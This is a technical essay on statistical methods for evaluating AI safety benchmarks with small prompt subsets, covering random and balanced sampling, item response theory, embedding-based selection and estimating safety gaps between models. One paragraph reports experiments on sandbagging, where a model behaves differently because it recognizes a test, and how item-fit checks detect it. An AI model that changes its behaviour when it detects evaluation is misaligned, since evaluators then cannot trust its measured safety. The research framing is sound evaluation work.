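In the headline case of 50 HellaSwag items, the search reduced the error by only 12% compared with a random baseline. At 400 items, the reductions were 31% to 61%. For the random baseline, Wang and colleagues fitted a curve that converts subset scores into full scores and kept the subset with the lowest error. For a model that gets 80% of questions right, the uncorrected score on 50 random questions would have a standard error of 5.7 points, more than twice the baseline's error on HellaSwag.

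The fitted curve helps because the evaluator can tell from the earlier models' results whether the chosen items are easier than the rest. If the earlier models all score three points higher on the subset than on the full benchmark, the evaluator can lower a new model's score by three points. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks and found that a random sample with a regression to fill in the missing answers outperformed most of them. Bowyer and colleagues improved existing selection methods by changing only the regression. Their own selection method did better still with 30 or more earlier models but performed poorly with very few.

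Li and Xiong found that plain random sampling did well on average, but its results varied from one draw to the next. On MMLU, GSM8K and HellaSwag, random sampling and the two direct searches had the smallest errors, ahead of clustering. Random subsets of MMLU were also slightly closer in meaning to the full benchmark than annealed subsets were at five of the six sizes tested.

*SubLIME* (Saranathan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) needs results from only 5 to 20 earlier models. It trains a predictor to estimate how well a candidate subset will reproduce the full ranking, using those results and measures of the items' difficulty, quality and variety. The paper reports that, on ten benchmarks, its subsets of 1 to 20% of the items preserve rankings better than those chosen by other efficient methods. Li and Xiong cite an earlier study by the SubLIME group as evidence that random sampling is already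 a good baseline.

Picking items from earlier models' results helps most when the subset is very small. In *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) measured the smallest difference in accuracy at which a subset ranks two models correctly at least 80% of the time. With ten MMLU questions, that difference was 12.5 points for tinyBenchmarks and 20 for random sampling. With about 250 questions or more, random sampling was competitive, and every method could detect differences of 2 points or less. Anchor Points was the best method at ten questions but the worst at 1,000, where nearly half of its clusters contained a single item.

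The large gains at 400 items in the EssenceBench table do not fit this pattern. They may reflect a more thorough search, but the test conditions were also favorable. Wang and colleagues sorted models from one leaderboard into ten groups by score and held out a tenth of each group for testing, so the models used for selection included some that scored close to each test model.

### Tests on safety benchmarks

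In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) applied item response theory to six safety benchmarks. The table shows how closely the ranking of ten held-out models on a subset of items matched their ranking on the full benchmark. A value of 1 means perfect agreement.

| Benchmark (subset/full size) | Adaptive | Fixed, most informative | Fixed, spread over difficulty | Random |
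|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 (6/5,694) | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team (51/1,000) | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench (17/400) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafety (20/100) | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| WMDP, biology (78/1,273) | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench (over 3,000/11,435) | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

Six well-chosen prompts from AIR-Bench rank models far better than six random ones, but random selection catches up at about 50 prompts. On SafetyBench, choosing the most informative items does worse than choosing at random, even with more than 3,000 items. Both results are for rankings, which are easier to estimate than the size of a safety gap between models.

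In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) measured score errors on eight benchmarks with up to 192 models. They built a 25-item test for each of three traits. Compared with random items given the same score correction, these tests reduced error by 24% for strictness in refusing, 15% for truthfulness and 3% for context-dependent harm. Ten adaptive items beat ten random ones by 18 to 34% on three benchmarks. By 50 items, random selection matched or beat adaptive selection on five of the eight benchmarks, so an evaluator with a budget of 400 items should expect little advantage over random selection from either kind of test.

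Estimates of which items are informative are noisy. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split the models in half and found the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, those items kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other half. Statistical priors that pull extreme estimates towards typical values raised this to 68%.

Selection may be more useful when people do the grading. In *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?*, Zouhar, Cui and Sachan (2025) used automatic scores and the variety of the outputs to find translations that would best reveal differences between systems. Their selection needed about 70% of the human annotations to match the rankings from random selection. However, items chosen because models disagree on them will usually exaggerate the average difference between models.

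### Selection without any model answers

A new benchmark has no past results. Collecting them from 20 models on all 4,000 prompts takes 80,000 answers, as many as 200 evaluations of 400 prompts each. Two teams therefore published methods in 2026 that select prompts by their text.

Yao, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Coresets Before Score Sets*, combined 35 benchmarks with more than 61,000 prompts and tested 18 models. They compute a text embedding for each prompt together with its reference answer. They then choose a subset A that makes

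Σ maxⱼ wᵢⱼ, summed over all prompts i, with j ranging over A,

as large as possible, where wᵢⱼ is the similarity between prompts i and j. Every prompt should thus have a close representative in the subset. With 80 prompts, the average relative error in the overall score was 5.0%, compared with 8.4% for random selection. With 200 prompts, it was 5.3% and 7.9%.

Applying the same formula to embeddings learned from past answers gave an error of 14.1% with 80 prompts, worse than random selection. The learned similarities varied considerably depending on which of the 18 models the team used. Choosing the hardest prompts was much worse, with errors of nearly 70%.

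The random baseline may have been weak. The overall score weights all benchmarks equally, but one benchmark supplies about a fifth of the prompts, so a random draw from the combined list would often miss small benchmarks entirely. The main method keeps the benchmarks separate when it measures similarity. A version without this separation also beat random selection, but a random sample stratified by benchmark would have been a fairer baseline.

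Kjorvezir, Djukanović and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs*, link prompts with similar embeddings and look for the largest subset that contains no linked pair. In tests of 66 models on four benchmarks, removing 64 to 82% of the prompts left the rankings almost unchanged, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.98 with the full ranking, but random subsets of the same size matched it slightly better on average.

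Their subsets cover topics more evenly than the benchmark does. In one example, the share of mathematics questions fell from 12.5% to 6.4% and the share of biology questions rose from 5.9% to 11.7%. An evaluator who wants the benchmark's own safety gap would have to reweight the results to undo such shifts. The team also found that prompts with similar embeddings tend to share a category and difficulty level but are not interchangeable, so embeddings can't fully replace past answers.

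### What a fixed subset gives up

In a fixed subset, the chosen items have an inclusion probability of 1 and all the others have 0, so the estimate is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased and has no sampling error bar. Keeping the best of 100 random subsets has the same problems, because it makes some items more likely to be included than others by an unknown amount. Neyman made the same objection to Gini and Galvani's selection of 29 districts.

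Researchers test the subset's estimates against the true scores of models they left out when choosing the items. The resulting error bar is meaningful if the next model resembles a random draw from the same pool of models, but it is a poor guide to the error for a model trained differently.

For example, suppose 200 of the 4,000 prompts disguise harmful requests as fiction, and every earlier model either refused them all or answered them all. Clustering would represent them with one prompt that carries 5% of the total weight. If new training makes a model refuse half of them, they contribute 2.5 points to its true unsafe rate, but the single prompt adds either 0 or 5 points to the estimate. The error is 2.5 points either way, about twice the standard error of a simple random sample of 400.

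This approach can also fail on prompts that earlier models always refused. Both safety studies dropped items on which all models behaved alike, since such items can't separate those models. Suppose earlier models always refused 3,000 of the 4,000 prompts, and a change in training made a new model answer 2% of those 3,000 unsafely. That would add 1.5 percentage points to its unsafe rate, and a test without those prompts would miss the increase. A random sample of 400 would contain about 300 of them, and the new model would answer six of those unsafely on average.

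### Models unlike the earlier ones

Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy fell markedly when they predicted the scores of models stronger than those used for training, and that few methods then beat a simple average over random items. The exception was their own method, based on a correction for unequal selection probabilities, which they report consistently beat the simple average even for stronger models, though usually by a modest amount. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, an anonymous conference submission, likewise reports that the assumed consistency between old and new models does not generalize well, and proposes choosing items separately for each new model.

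*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) tests how well earlier models' results predict a new model's scores on whole benchmarks, rather than on single items. For each of 27 models, the predictor used only the results of models released earlier and one, five or ten of the new model's own scores. Adding those few scores improved the predictions more than adding more earlier models did.

Both safety studies randomly assigned some models to item selection and others to testing, so neither tested its items on later models as a group. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that the same items may not stay informative for future models.

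Their experiments with *sandbagging*, in which a model behaves differently because it recognizes a test, hint at what a change in training might do. They told models to be as cautious as possible and checked whether the pattern of safe and unsafe answers still fitted the item parameters. The check flagged 10% of ordinary models, 35% of runs in which models were cautious on every item, and about 90% of runs in which they were cautious only in their weakest harm category. The old order of difficulty therefore often survived when models were cautious on every item. By analogy, training that makes a model more cautious in general might leave a selected subset usable, while a fix for one kind of harm could make the subset misleading. But these models changed because of a prompt, and retraining could have different effects.

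### Past difficulty as a balancing feature

An evaluator can supply past results to the cube method as features and still select items at random. With equal inclusion probabilities, a sample balanced on an earlier model's answers has exactly the same unsafe rate for that model as the full benchmark. If this holds for every earlier model, Li and Xiong's Q is zero. The cube method therefore has the same target as their search, but it also gives every item a known chance of selection.

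In the example with three groups of prompts, balancing on the groups would reduce the standard error of the new model's unsafe rate from 1.29 to about 0.93 points. If the new model's training had changed so much that its failures no longer followed the groups, the standard error would return to about 1.29. The estimate would still be unbiased, whereas a fixed subset chosen from the same past results could give a misleading estimate.

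The simplest feature is each item's unsafe rate among earlier models. With 20 models, this rate has a standard error of up to 11 percentage points. This noise makes the feature less useful but doesn't bias the estimate. An evaluator with enough past results could use item response theory instead. Balancing on each item's difficulty bₖ alone would miss part of the pattern, because the chance of an unsafe answer is a curved function of difficulty. Balancing on the predicted chance of an unsafe answer at low, medium and high ability would be better, and adds three features.

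Yauney and colleagues ran the closest test so far. One of their methods groups items by earlier models' confidence and draws at random within each group. With up to 100 items, it could detect smaller differences between models than plain random sampling, but by about 250 items plain random sampling was competitive.

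## How many features can be balanced before the gain is lost

An evaluator could have a long list of features to balance: hazard, language, length, user type, style, and several measures of how earlier models did on each prompt. Each feature adds at least one balancing equation. Tillé advises survey designers to choose few variables, because beyond some point adding more no longer improves accuracy. But Davezies and colleagues favor a long list for randomized trials, because researchers rarely know beforehand which features will predict the outcome, and a longer list is more likely to include them.

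### Why crossed strata run out of items

Stratifying on every combination of features soon produces too many cells. Ten two-valued features make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cells, so a benchmark of 4,000 prompts has about four prompts per cell, and a sample of 400 has an average of 0.39. Proportional stratification would have to take one prompt from about 39% of the cells and none from the others. If a separate random draw decides whether to take a prompt from each cell, the sample size itself varies, with a standard deviation of about 16 prompts. If half the benchmark is in French, the extra strata make the balance on language worse than under simple random sampling, since the standard deviation of the number of French prompts in the sample rises from 9.5 to 11.

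National statistical offices have the same problem on a larger scale. Falorsi and Righi (2008), in *A balanced sampling approach for multi-way stratification designs for small area estimation*, describe an Italian business survey that must publish results for 465 classes of economic activity, 395 combinations of activity and company size, and 961 combinations of activity and region. These make 1,821 groups, but crossing the three classifications produces more than 37,000 non-empty strata. Survey designers can merge categories or drop a classification, but some of the groups may then have no companies in the sample.

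### Thirty covariates, one of which matters

Davezies and colleagues studied how balance worsens as the number of features grows. They consider a researcher who divides n participants between treatment and control and wants the two groups to have the same averages on p covariates, as features are called in the trial literature. They measure imbalance by squaring the difference between the two groups' averages on each covariate and adding up the squares.

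For stratification they find three regimes, which depend on how the number of covariates, p, compares with ln n, the natural logarithm of the number of participants. When p is far below ln n, stratifying balances the groups better than complete randomization, which fixes the group sizes and ignores the covariates. When p is around ln n, the balance deteriorates quickly. When p is far above ln n, most occupied cells contain a single participant, and stratifying is about as good as tossing a coin for each person, which is worse than complete randomization because coin tosses don't fix the group sizes. For covariates spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected imbalance is p/(3n) with complete randomization and four times that with coin tosses.

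The logarithm appears because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of covariates, so doubling the number of participants allows only one more two-valued covariate. For 500 participants, ln n is about 6.

Davezies and colleagues prove that the cube method's expected imbalance is at most 4(p + 1)²/n² for p covariates and n participants, if the landing phase uses linear programming and weights all covariates equally. With 500 participants and ten evenly spread covariates, this limit is 29% of the imbalance under complete randomization. The limit stays below the imbalance under complete randomization for up to 39 such covariates, and the actual imbalance can be much smaller than the limit.

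Their first simulation tested whether balancing on useless covariates reduces precision. They ran it 5,000 times with 500 participants and up to 30 covariates, only one of which affected the outcome. The cube method was about as precise with all 30 covariates as with the useful one alone. Stratifying at each covariate's median became less precise than complete randomization with more than six covariates, and stratifying at the quartiles did so with more than three. *Matched pairs*, in which the researcher pairs similar participants and randomly treats one of each pair, was always more precise than complete randomization but became less precise than the cube method with more than three covariates.

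A second simulation used data from a field experiment on whether telling people that an election is close changes their beliefs and voting. Davezies and colleagues built an artificial population of 50,000 people from the data and drew 10,000 trials of each size. The cube method balanced the average and the average square of every covariate, so 12 covariates meant up to 24 equations. For each number of participants in the first column, the table gives the number each method needs to match the precision of complete randomization.

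| Complete randomization | Covariates | Stratified | Matched pairs | Cube method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 81 | 64 | 65 |
| 100 | 12 | 524 | 75 | 65 |
| 500 | 1 | 419 | 328 | 330 |
| 500 | 12 | 847 | 364 | 330 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 829 | 646 | 669 |
| 1,000 | 12 | 1,330 | 717 | 656 |

The stratified results with 12 covariates are poor partly because the estimator adjusts for every stratum separately. The cube results hardly change as covariates are added, even for 100 participants in two groups of about 50. The 11 extra covariates didn't improve them, and almost all the gain came from the single covariate, each person's belief about the election before the experiment.

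Davezies and colleagues also calculate that, with three covariates, redrawing would take more than a million draws to produce 1,000 assignments as well balanced as the cube method's average. With ten covariates, it would take almost a trillion.

### From half of a trial to a tenth of a benchmark

A trial uses all its participants, whereas the evaluator keeps a tenth of the prompts and discards the rest. One of Davezies and colleagues' results covers both cases. If a feature's values never exceed K in size, its imbalance with q balancing equations is less than

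K × q/(c × n),

where n counts all the units to be divided and c is the smallest chance of assignment to either group. In an even split of 500 participants, c × n is 250. For 4,000 prompts with a selection chance of 0.1, it is 400. In both cases the product is the size of the smaller group, so the length of the benchmark doesn't matter. A sample of 400 from 40,000 prompts has room for no more features than a sample of 400 from 4,000.

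By the same formula, imbalance becomes negligible relative to ordinary sampling error in large samples if the number of features grows more slowly than the square root of the sample size. This rule describes growth and doesn't set a cutoff, such as 20 features for a sample of 400. The simulation with 30 covariates had groups of 250. Relative to the square root of the sample size, that was as demanding as balancing about 38 features in a sample of 400.

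The square-root rule applies to features with bounded values, such as labels. Features with occasional extreme values allow fewer equations. If only the first four moments of a feature are finite, the proven rate falls from the square root to the fourth root. Prompt length could cause this problem if a few prompts contain whole documents, and an evaluator can avoid it by balancing on the logarithm of length.

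Moving from a trial to a benchmark hurts stratification more. A trial with 4,000 participants and 1,024 cells has about four people per cell, so it could put about two of them in each group. If a benchmark has four prompts per cell and each has a one-in-ten chance of selection, the sample should include 0.4 prompts from each cell on average, but a cell can only contribute whole prompts.

### The items left over after the flight

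Deville and Tillé's worst-case bound comes from the few items that are still undecided when the flight phase stops. Write πₖ* for item k's probability at that point and sₖ for its final status, 1 if selected and 0 if not. The flight keeps every feature total exact, so any error must come from the landing:

X̂ − X = Σ (xₖ/πₖ)(sₖ − πₖ*), summed over the undecided items.

At most p items are undecided, where p is the number of equations, including the one for sample size. Each factor sₖ − πₖ* lies between −1 and 1, so the error can't exceed p times the largest |xₖ/πₖ|. With equal inclusion probabilities, dividing this limit by N gives a limit of p × max|xₖ|/n on the error in the feature's average.

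A fixed sample size tightens the limit. Adding the same number to every xₖ then leaves the error unchanged, so the feature can be measured from its own average x̄. Deville and Tillé's version for this case is

(p − 1) × max|xₖ − x̄|/n.

In the example of drawing 25 units from 100 numbered units, p is 2 and the formula gives 49.5/25 = 1.98. The simulated standard error was 1.17, and the *design effect* (the variance divided by the variance under simple random sampling) was 0.055.

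For a feature that half of the 4,000 prompts have, the limit is (p − 1) × 0.5/400, so each equation after the first adds an eighth of a percentage point. At p = 20 the limit is 2.4 points, which equals the standard error of the feature's share under simple random sampling, √(0.9 × 0.25/400).

The factor p − 1 can be slightly too small. Suppose 2,001 of the 4,000 prompts are in French and the evaluator balances only on sample size and language. The sample must contain 200.1 French prompts on average, so it must sometimes contain at least 201. The French share is then off by at least 0.225 points, above the formula's limit of 0.125. The proof wrongly assumes that a fixed sample size leaves at most p − 1 items undecided. Using p as the factor is safe. It doubles the limit in the example with 100 units but raises the limit for 20 equations only from 2.4 to 2.5 points.

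The guarantee is much weaker for rare features. If only 40 prompts have a label, the formula gives 4.7 points at p = 20, ten times the standard error under simple random sampling. An evaluator who cares about a rare label should therefore keep balancing on it until late in the landing phase.

All of these limits assume that every leftover item shifts the sample's balance in the same direction. If the landing phase instead tossed a fair coin for each of 20 leftover prompts, half of them French, the French share would have a standard error of about 0.28 points. That is an eighth of the figure under simple random sampling, even though the coin tosses are not designed to balance the sample.

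### From an unbalanced feature to an error in the gap

How much an error in a feature's share shifts the estimated safety gap depends on how strongly the feature affects the gap. Jauslin, Panahbehagh and Tillé (2022), in *Sequential Spatially Balanced Sampling*, give a formula that multiplies the imbalance by the features' effects on the outcome. If the gap between models A and B is 5 points wider on French prompts than on the others, a French share that is 2.4 points too high shifts the estimated gap by 0.12 points. By comparison, the standard error of the gap under simple random sampling is 1.25 points.

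The shifts from 20 features don't simply add up, because the same leftover items cause all of them. It is easier to treat the linear prediction as a single feature. If its variance over the benchmark is V, simple random sampling contributes (1 − n/N) × V/n to the variance of the estimate. Coin tosses for p typical leftover items contribute at most about p × V/(4n²). The share of the predictable variance that survives balancing is therefore roughly

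p / (4n(1 − n/N)).

For 20 equations and 400 items, this is 1.4%. The formula is only a rough guide, since it gives 2.7% for Deville and Tillé's example with 100 units, where the simulated value was 5.5%. If we double the estimate to be cautious, we get 3% for 20 equations and 14% for 100. With an R² of 0.3, balancing on 100 equations would still reduce the standard error by about 14%, compared with 16% for perfect balance.

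Balancing on irrelevant features adds almost nothing to the variance. Falorsi and Righi use Deville and Tillé's approximation, in which the variance depends on the squared residuals multiplied by N/(N − p). With N = 4,000 prompts and p = 20 balancing equations, that factor is 1.005, which offsets the small amount of variation that irrelevant features appear to explain by chance. The penalty for fitting 20 slopes after the draw is larger, at 5%, because it depends on the 400 sampled items instead of all 4,000. The approximation ignores leftover items and assumes that the draw is otherwise highly random, but it agrees with the simulation in which 29 irrelevant covariates did no visible harm.

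### Quotas for labels and for families of prompts

The simplest remedy for too many cells is to balance on their *margins*, the totals for single labels, as with the 20 features for the AILuminate labels. Falorsi and Righi give each of the Italian survey's groups a balancing variable equal to πₖ for its members and 0 for all other companies. Each equation then fixes the number of companies drawn from one group, and 1,821 equations replace 37,000 strata.

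They also adjust the inclusion probabilities slightly so that every quota is a whole number. An evaluator could do the same for a hazard category with 333 prompts, where an inclusion probability of 0.1 gives a quota of 33.3. Lowering the probability to 33/333 makes the quota exactly 33, and each selected prompt then represents 10.09 prompts instead of 10.

Deville and Tillé report that the cube method can meet whole-number quotas exactly when there are two overlapping sets of labels, such as hazard and supplier. With three sets, this can be impossible. For example, one of four prompts might have none of the labels A, B and C, while the other three have A and B, A and C, and B and C respectively. Each label appears on two of the four prompts, so a balanced sample of two should include each label once, but no pair of prompts does.

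The number of equations can be a poor guide to how hard the problem is. SORRY-Bench has 440 base prompts, each in 21 versions, counting the original. Suppose an evaluator wants one version of every base prompt and an even mix of styles. That takes 440 equations for the base prompts and 20 more for the styles, or 460 for a sample of 440. The worst-case bound is useless here, but the problem is easy. The evaluator can shuffle the base prompts and the styles, then assign the styles in rotation, so that every style appears 20 or 21 times.

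If the evaluator also wants to balance length or past difficulty, rotation is not enough, and the cube method needs a version built for many small strata. In *Stratified balanced sampling*, Chauvet (2009) notes that balancing inside each stratum is very approximate when few items are drawn from each. His method instead balances the sample over the whole population while keeping the number from each stratum fixed. It runs a flight phase in each stratum, pools the undecided items for another flight phase, and then runs a single landing phase, so that rounding errors don't build up across strata. Chauvet shows that, with two items per stratum, this improves precision if the features explain the outcome well over the whole population.

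The flight over the pooled items is slow when there are hundreds of strata. In *Fast balanced sampling for highly stratified population*, Hasler and Tillé (2014) developed a method that adds the strata one at a time and removes each stratum's equation once all its items are decided. This works well if every quota is a whole number. Otherwise, some strata are never fully decided, and their equations accumulate.

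Jauslin and colleagues solved this problem in 2021 by working with a small block of items and counting only the strata that appear in it. With two features, six items from three strata involve five equations, which leaves one direction to move in. They tested the three methods on 2,025 hectares of Swiss land, three from each of 675 municipalities.

| Average number drawn per municipality | Chauvet | Hasler and Tillé | Jauslin and colleagues |
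|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 418 seconds | 0.40 seconds | 0.42 seconds |
| 1.4 | 702 seconds | 401 seconds | 0.53 seconds |

The three methods had similar variances, so speed is the main reason to choose one over another. An evaluator who could run only 220 of SORRY-Bench's 440 base prompts would average half a prompt per stratum, as in the second row.

### Looser balance and tighter balance

Some statisticians prefer to relax the less important balancing equations. Tillé mentions *penalized balanced sampling*, a method by Jay Breidt and Guillaume Chauvet, which allows this and can help when a survey needs estimates for many small groups. An evaluator might balance strictly on sample size and hazard but only loosely on rare style labels.

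The *Gram–Schmidt walk* has an explicit setting for this compromise. *Balancing covariates in randomized experiments with the Gram–Schmidt walk design* (Harshaw, Sävje and colleagues, 2019) adapts it from an algorithm for splitting vectors into two groups with similar sums. The design gives every participant an artificial covariate that nobody else shares, so it can't be balanced. The more weight these artificial covariates receive, the closer the assignment is to independent coin tosses. With less weight on them, the real covariates balance better, but the assignments depend more on each other, and the error could be larger if the real covariates turn out to be irrelevant.

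Harshaw and colleagues prove a limit on the imbalance of every linear function of the covariates at once. The variance of the imbalance is smaller than under full randomization by a factor of roughly the sample size divided by the number of covariates, or about 20 for 400 participants and 20 covariates. They also show that the estimate's mean squared error is no greater than the smallest loss of a *ridge regression*, which predicts outcomes from covariates while penalizing large coefficients. The regression doesn't have to be run, because the design adjusts for the covariates in advance.

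Davezies and colleagues object that the choice of setting is critical but hard to justify, and say the cube method doesn't require one. But a cube user can't specify how much protection to keep against a failure like the one in the eight-item example. The Gram–Schmidt walk would need some adaptation for benchmarks, since its main results are for an even split and Harshaw and colleagues treat unequal assignment probabilities as an extension.

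In July 2026, Hasler and colleagues published a genetic algorithm designed to achieve tighter balance. It works on whole designs, where a design is a list of possible samples and their probabilities. It starts with eight designs made from random orderings of the population. In one version, each round merges the samples from two designs and adds a very well-balanced sample. Linear programming then finds the probabilities that give the best average balance while keeping every inclusion probability exact, and the new design replaces the worst of the eight.

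In simulations with 200 or 500 units and 10 or 15 balancing variables, the average squared imbalance was 4 to 22% of the cube method's. On data from 284 Swedish municipalities, it was 4 to 56%. The slowest simulation, with 500 units and 15 variables, took 26 minutes, and the slowest run on the municipal data took 42 minutes.

That is a lot of computing for little benefit in the benchmark example. If the cube method leaves about 3% of the predictable variance and R² is 0.3, perfect balance would further reduce the variance by less than 1% of its value under simple random sampling. The genetic algorithm also loses much of the randomness, because each linear program produces a design with no more possible samples than there are units in the population (at most 500 for 500 units). The extra balance is more worthwhile for small samples with many features, where leftover items make up a larger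 share of the sample.

### Adding pairs of features

To control combinations of labels, an evaluator can add a feature for each pair. Ten features have 45 pairs, so balancing the features, their pairs and the sample size takes 56 equations, far fewer than the 1,024 cells of full stratification.

| Two-valued features | Cells if all are crossed | Items per cell in a sample of 400 | Equations without pairs | Equations with all pairs |
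|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 12.5 | 6 | 16 |
| 8 | 256 | 1.6 | 9 | 37 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.39 | 11 | 56 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 0.01 | 16 | 121 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.0004 | 21 | 211 |

With 56 equations, Deville and Tillé's formula gives a limit of 6.9 points for a feature that half the prompts have. That is almost three times the simple-random standard error, so the worst-case guarantee is worthless. By the rough calculation, typical draws would still leave only 4 to 8% of the predictable variance. The practical obstacle is the landing phase, because 56 equations are too many for linear programming, so the algorithm would have to drop pairs one by one.

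Labels with many values produce more pairs. The AILuminate labels need 20 equations, and balancing every pair of labels as well would add 115 more, 55 of them for hazard combined with style. By the rough formula, the extra equations would leave another 8 to 16% of the predictable variance unremoved. With an R² of 0.3, the pairs would have to raise R² by about 0.02 to 0.05 to make up for that. They could do so on a benchmark where most failures depend on particular combinations, but not on one where hazard and user type act separately.

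The threshold for a single extra feature is much lower. When R² is 0.3, one more feature is worth adding if it raises R² by 0.0002 to 0.0004, which is too small to measure reliably on 4,000 prompts. Irrelevant features therefore do little harm to the estimate itself, at least while the sample is much larger than the list of features. Tillé also recommends a short list because each added feature makes the estimated variance less stable, and that concern is harder to dismiss.

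### Which features to choose

Tillé recommends picking variables that correlate closely with the outcomes of interest and not too closely with each other. Two labels that nearly always occur together use two equations but predict little more than either label alone. When a survey has several outcomes, the variables together should predict all of them. The estimate stays unbiased even if a feature is wrong, and occasional labeling errors barely change the feature's correlation with the outcome. An evaluator can therefore have a language model label the prompts for style or ambiguity without checking every label.

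Davezies and colleagues give priority to earlier measurements of the outcome, since these usually predict it best. Of 104 trials published in leading economics journals from 2019 to 2023, 65% had measured the outcome beforehand, but only 23% used those measurements to assign participants. For a benchmark, the equivalent measurement is how often earlier models answered each prompt unsafely.

For a sample of 400, about 20 equations is a sensible target, because linear programming can still finish the draw and the loss from leftover items is around 3% of the gain at most. Sample size comes first, followed by any category with its own published result, because balancing on a category also guarantees it enough prompts. Measures of past difficulty come next, and then the labels that add most to R² when the evaluator regresses earlier models' answers on them. Pairs of features should come last,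 and only where earlier models have failed on a particular combination.

With 20 balancing equations on a benchmark like AILuminate, 12 would cover hazard and sample size together. Three more would cover predicted unsafe rates at low, medium and high ability, and user type and the logarithm of length would take one each. That leaves three for combinations of features suspected to matter, such as skilled users asking about a particular hazard.

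## Whether the gain carries over to a difference between two models

The 20 features suggested for a sample of 400 help because they predict unsafe answers. Comparing two models requires features that predict where the models differ, since the safety gap depends only on the items where exactly one model fails. A feature can predict each model's failures well and still be nearly useless for estimating the gap.

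### Balancing an item-by-item difference

Let aₖ and bₖ equal 1 if models A and B answer item k unsafely and 0 otherwise. If both models answer the same n items and every item has the same inclusion probability, the estimated gap is the sample average of dₖ = aₖ − bₖ. Now fit each model's outcomes to the features separately, as if the whole benchmark had been run:

aₖ = α·xₖ + eₖ and bₖ = β·xₖ + fₖ.

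Subtracting one from the other gives

dₖ = (α − β)·xₖ + (eₖ − fₖ).

A balanced sample gets the first part exactly right, so by the same residual-variance formula as for a single model,

Var ≈ (1 − n/N) × (S²(e) + S²(f) − 2S(e, f))/n = (1 − n/N) × (1 − R²) × S²(d)/n,

where S(e, f) is the covariance of the two models' residuals, and R² is now the share of the variance in d that the features explain.

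Balancing therefore removes the variance of (α − β)·x. If a feature raises both models' unsafe rates by the same amount, its coefficient in α − β is zero, and balancing on it gains nothing because giving both models the same items already cancels its effect.

### Good predictors of failure, poor predictors of the gap

In the running example, A alone fails on 5% of the 4,000 items, B alone on 2% and both on 3%. Suppose one topic covers 20% of the items and contains all the shared failures, while the other failures are spread evenly. A then fails on 20% of items inside the topic and 5% outside it, and B on 17% and 2%. The topic explains 4.9% of the variance in A's outcomes and 7.6% in B's. But the gap is 3 points both inside and outside the topic, so the topic explains none of the variance in d, and balancing on it leaves the standard error of the gap at 1.25 points.

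If each model had a separate sample of 400 items, balancing both samples on this topic would reduce the standard error from 1.65 to 1.60 points. Testing both models on the same items removes the variation that balancing would remove, and much more.

Balancing on a feature that affects only one model helps more. Suppose 25% of the items have a property that raises A-only failures from 2% to 14%, while B-only and shared failures are spread evenly. The gap between the models is then 12 points on those items and zero elsewhere. Even so, the property explains only 0.25 × 0.75 × 0.12² = 0.0027 of a variance of 0.0691, or 3.9%. The standard error falls from 1.25 to 1.22 points, which a simple random sample of about 415 items could match.

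Past difficulty looked like the most promising feature for a single model, but it can explain little of the difference between two models. In the earlier example, three groups of prompts based on older models' results explained about 47% of the variance in A's outcomes, with unsafe rates of 1%, 20% and 84%. If B's rates in those groups are 0.5%, 8% and 68%, its overall rate is 5% and the groups explain 45% of the variance in its outcomes. But A's and B's rates differ by only 0.5, 12 and 16 points in the three groups, so the groups explain less than 4% of the variance in d.

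| Feature | Variance explained in A | In B | In d | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic with all the shared failures | 4.9% | 7.6% | 0% | 1.25 points |
| Property that raises A-only failures | 3.7% | 0% | 3.9% | 1.22 points |
| Three groups by past difficulty | 47% | 45% | 3.7% | 1.22 points |

An evaluator who cares mainly about the gap between two models should therefore choose features by regressing the differences between earlier models on the labels, rather than those models' failures. If A and B come from different developers, a useful feature might be the difference between older models from those developers on each prompt. If B is a retrained version of A, it might be a label for the kind of request that the retraining targeted. One of the selection methods that Zouhar and colleagues tested for machine translation similarly selects items on which automatic scores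 vary between systems.

### Why rare disagreements limit the gain

There is a simple ceiling on R² for the gap. Suppose the features divide the items into groups. In any group, the difference between the models' unsafe rates can't exceed the share of items on which they disagree. If that share is at most r in every group, the average squared difference is at most r times the overall disagreement rate, and it follows that

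R² ≤ r.

The models in the example disagree on 7% of items overall. To explain 30% of the variance in d, the features would have to identify a group of prompts on which the models disagree at least 30% of the time.

The next table shows how much balancing improves the estimate of the gap at different values of R². The last two columns give one pattern of failures that would produce each value, assuming that the features identify a tenth of the prompts as risky for A and that failures by B alone are spread evenly across the prompts.

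| R² for d | Standard error (points) | Simple random sample with equal precision | A-only failures in the risky tenth | A-only failures elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 400 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.05 | 1.22 | 419 | 23% | 3.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.18 | 440 | 30% | 2.2% |
| 0.2 | 1.12 | 488 | 40% | 1.1% |
| 0.3 | 1.04 | 548 | 48% | 0.2% |

For an R² of 0.3, nearly every item that only model A fails has to be in that tenth of the benchmark, and the evaluator has to know which tenth before running either model.

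Whether a small gain is worthwhile depends on how much work it takes to get the features. With three human raters per answer, comparing two models takes six judgments per item. An R² of 0.04 saves about 15 items, or 90 judgments per comparison, which easily justifies balancing on labels that come with the benchmark but not running 20 older models on all 4,000 prompts to measure past difficulty. An R² of about 0.1, which saves 240 judgments per comparison, is a more reasonable threshold for creating new features, provided the evaluator expects to make many comparisons.

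### Four models on 9,415 Chinese prompts

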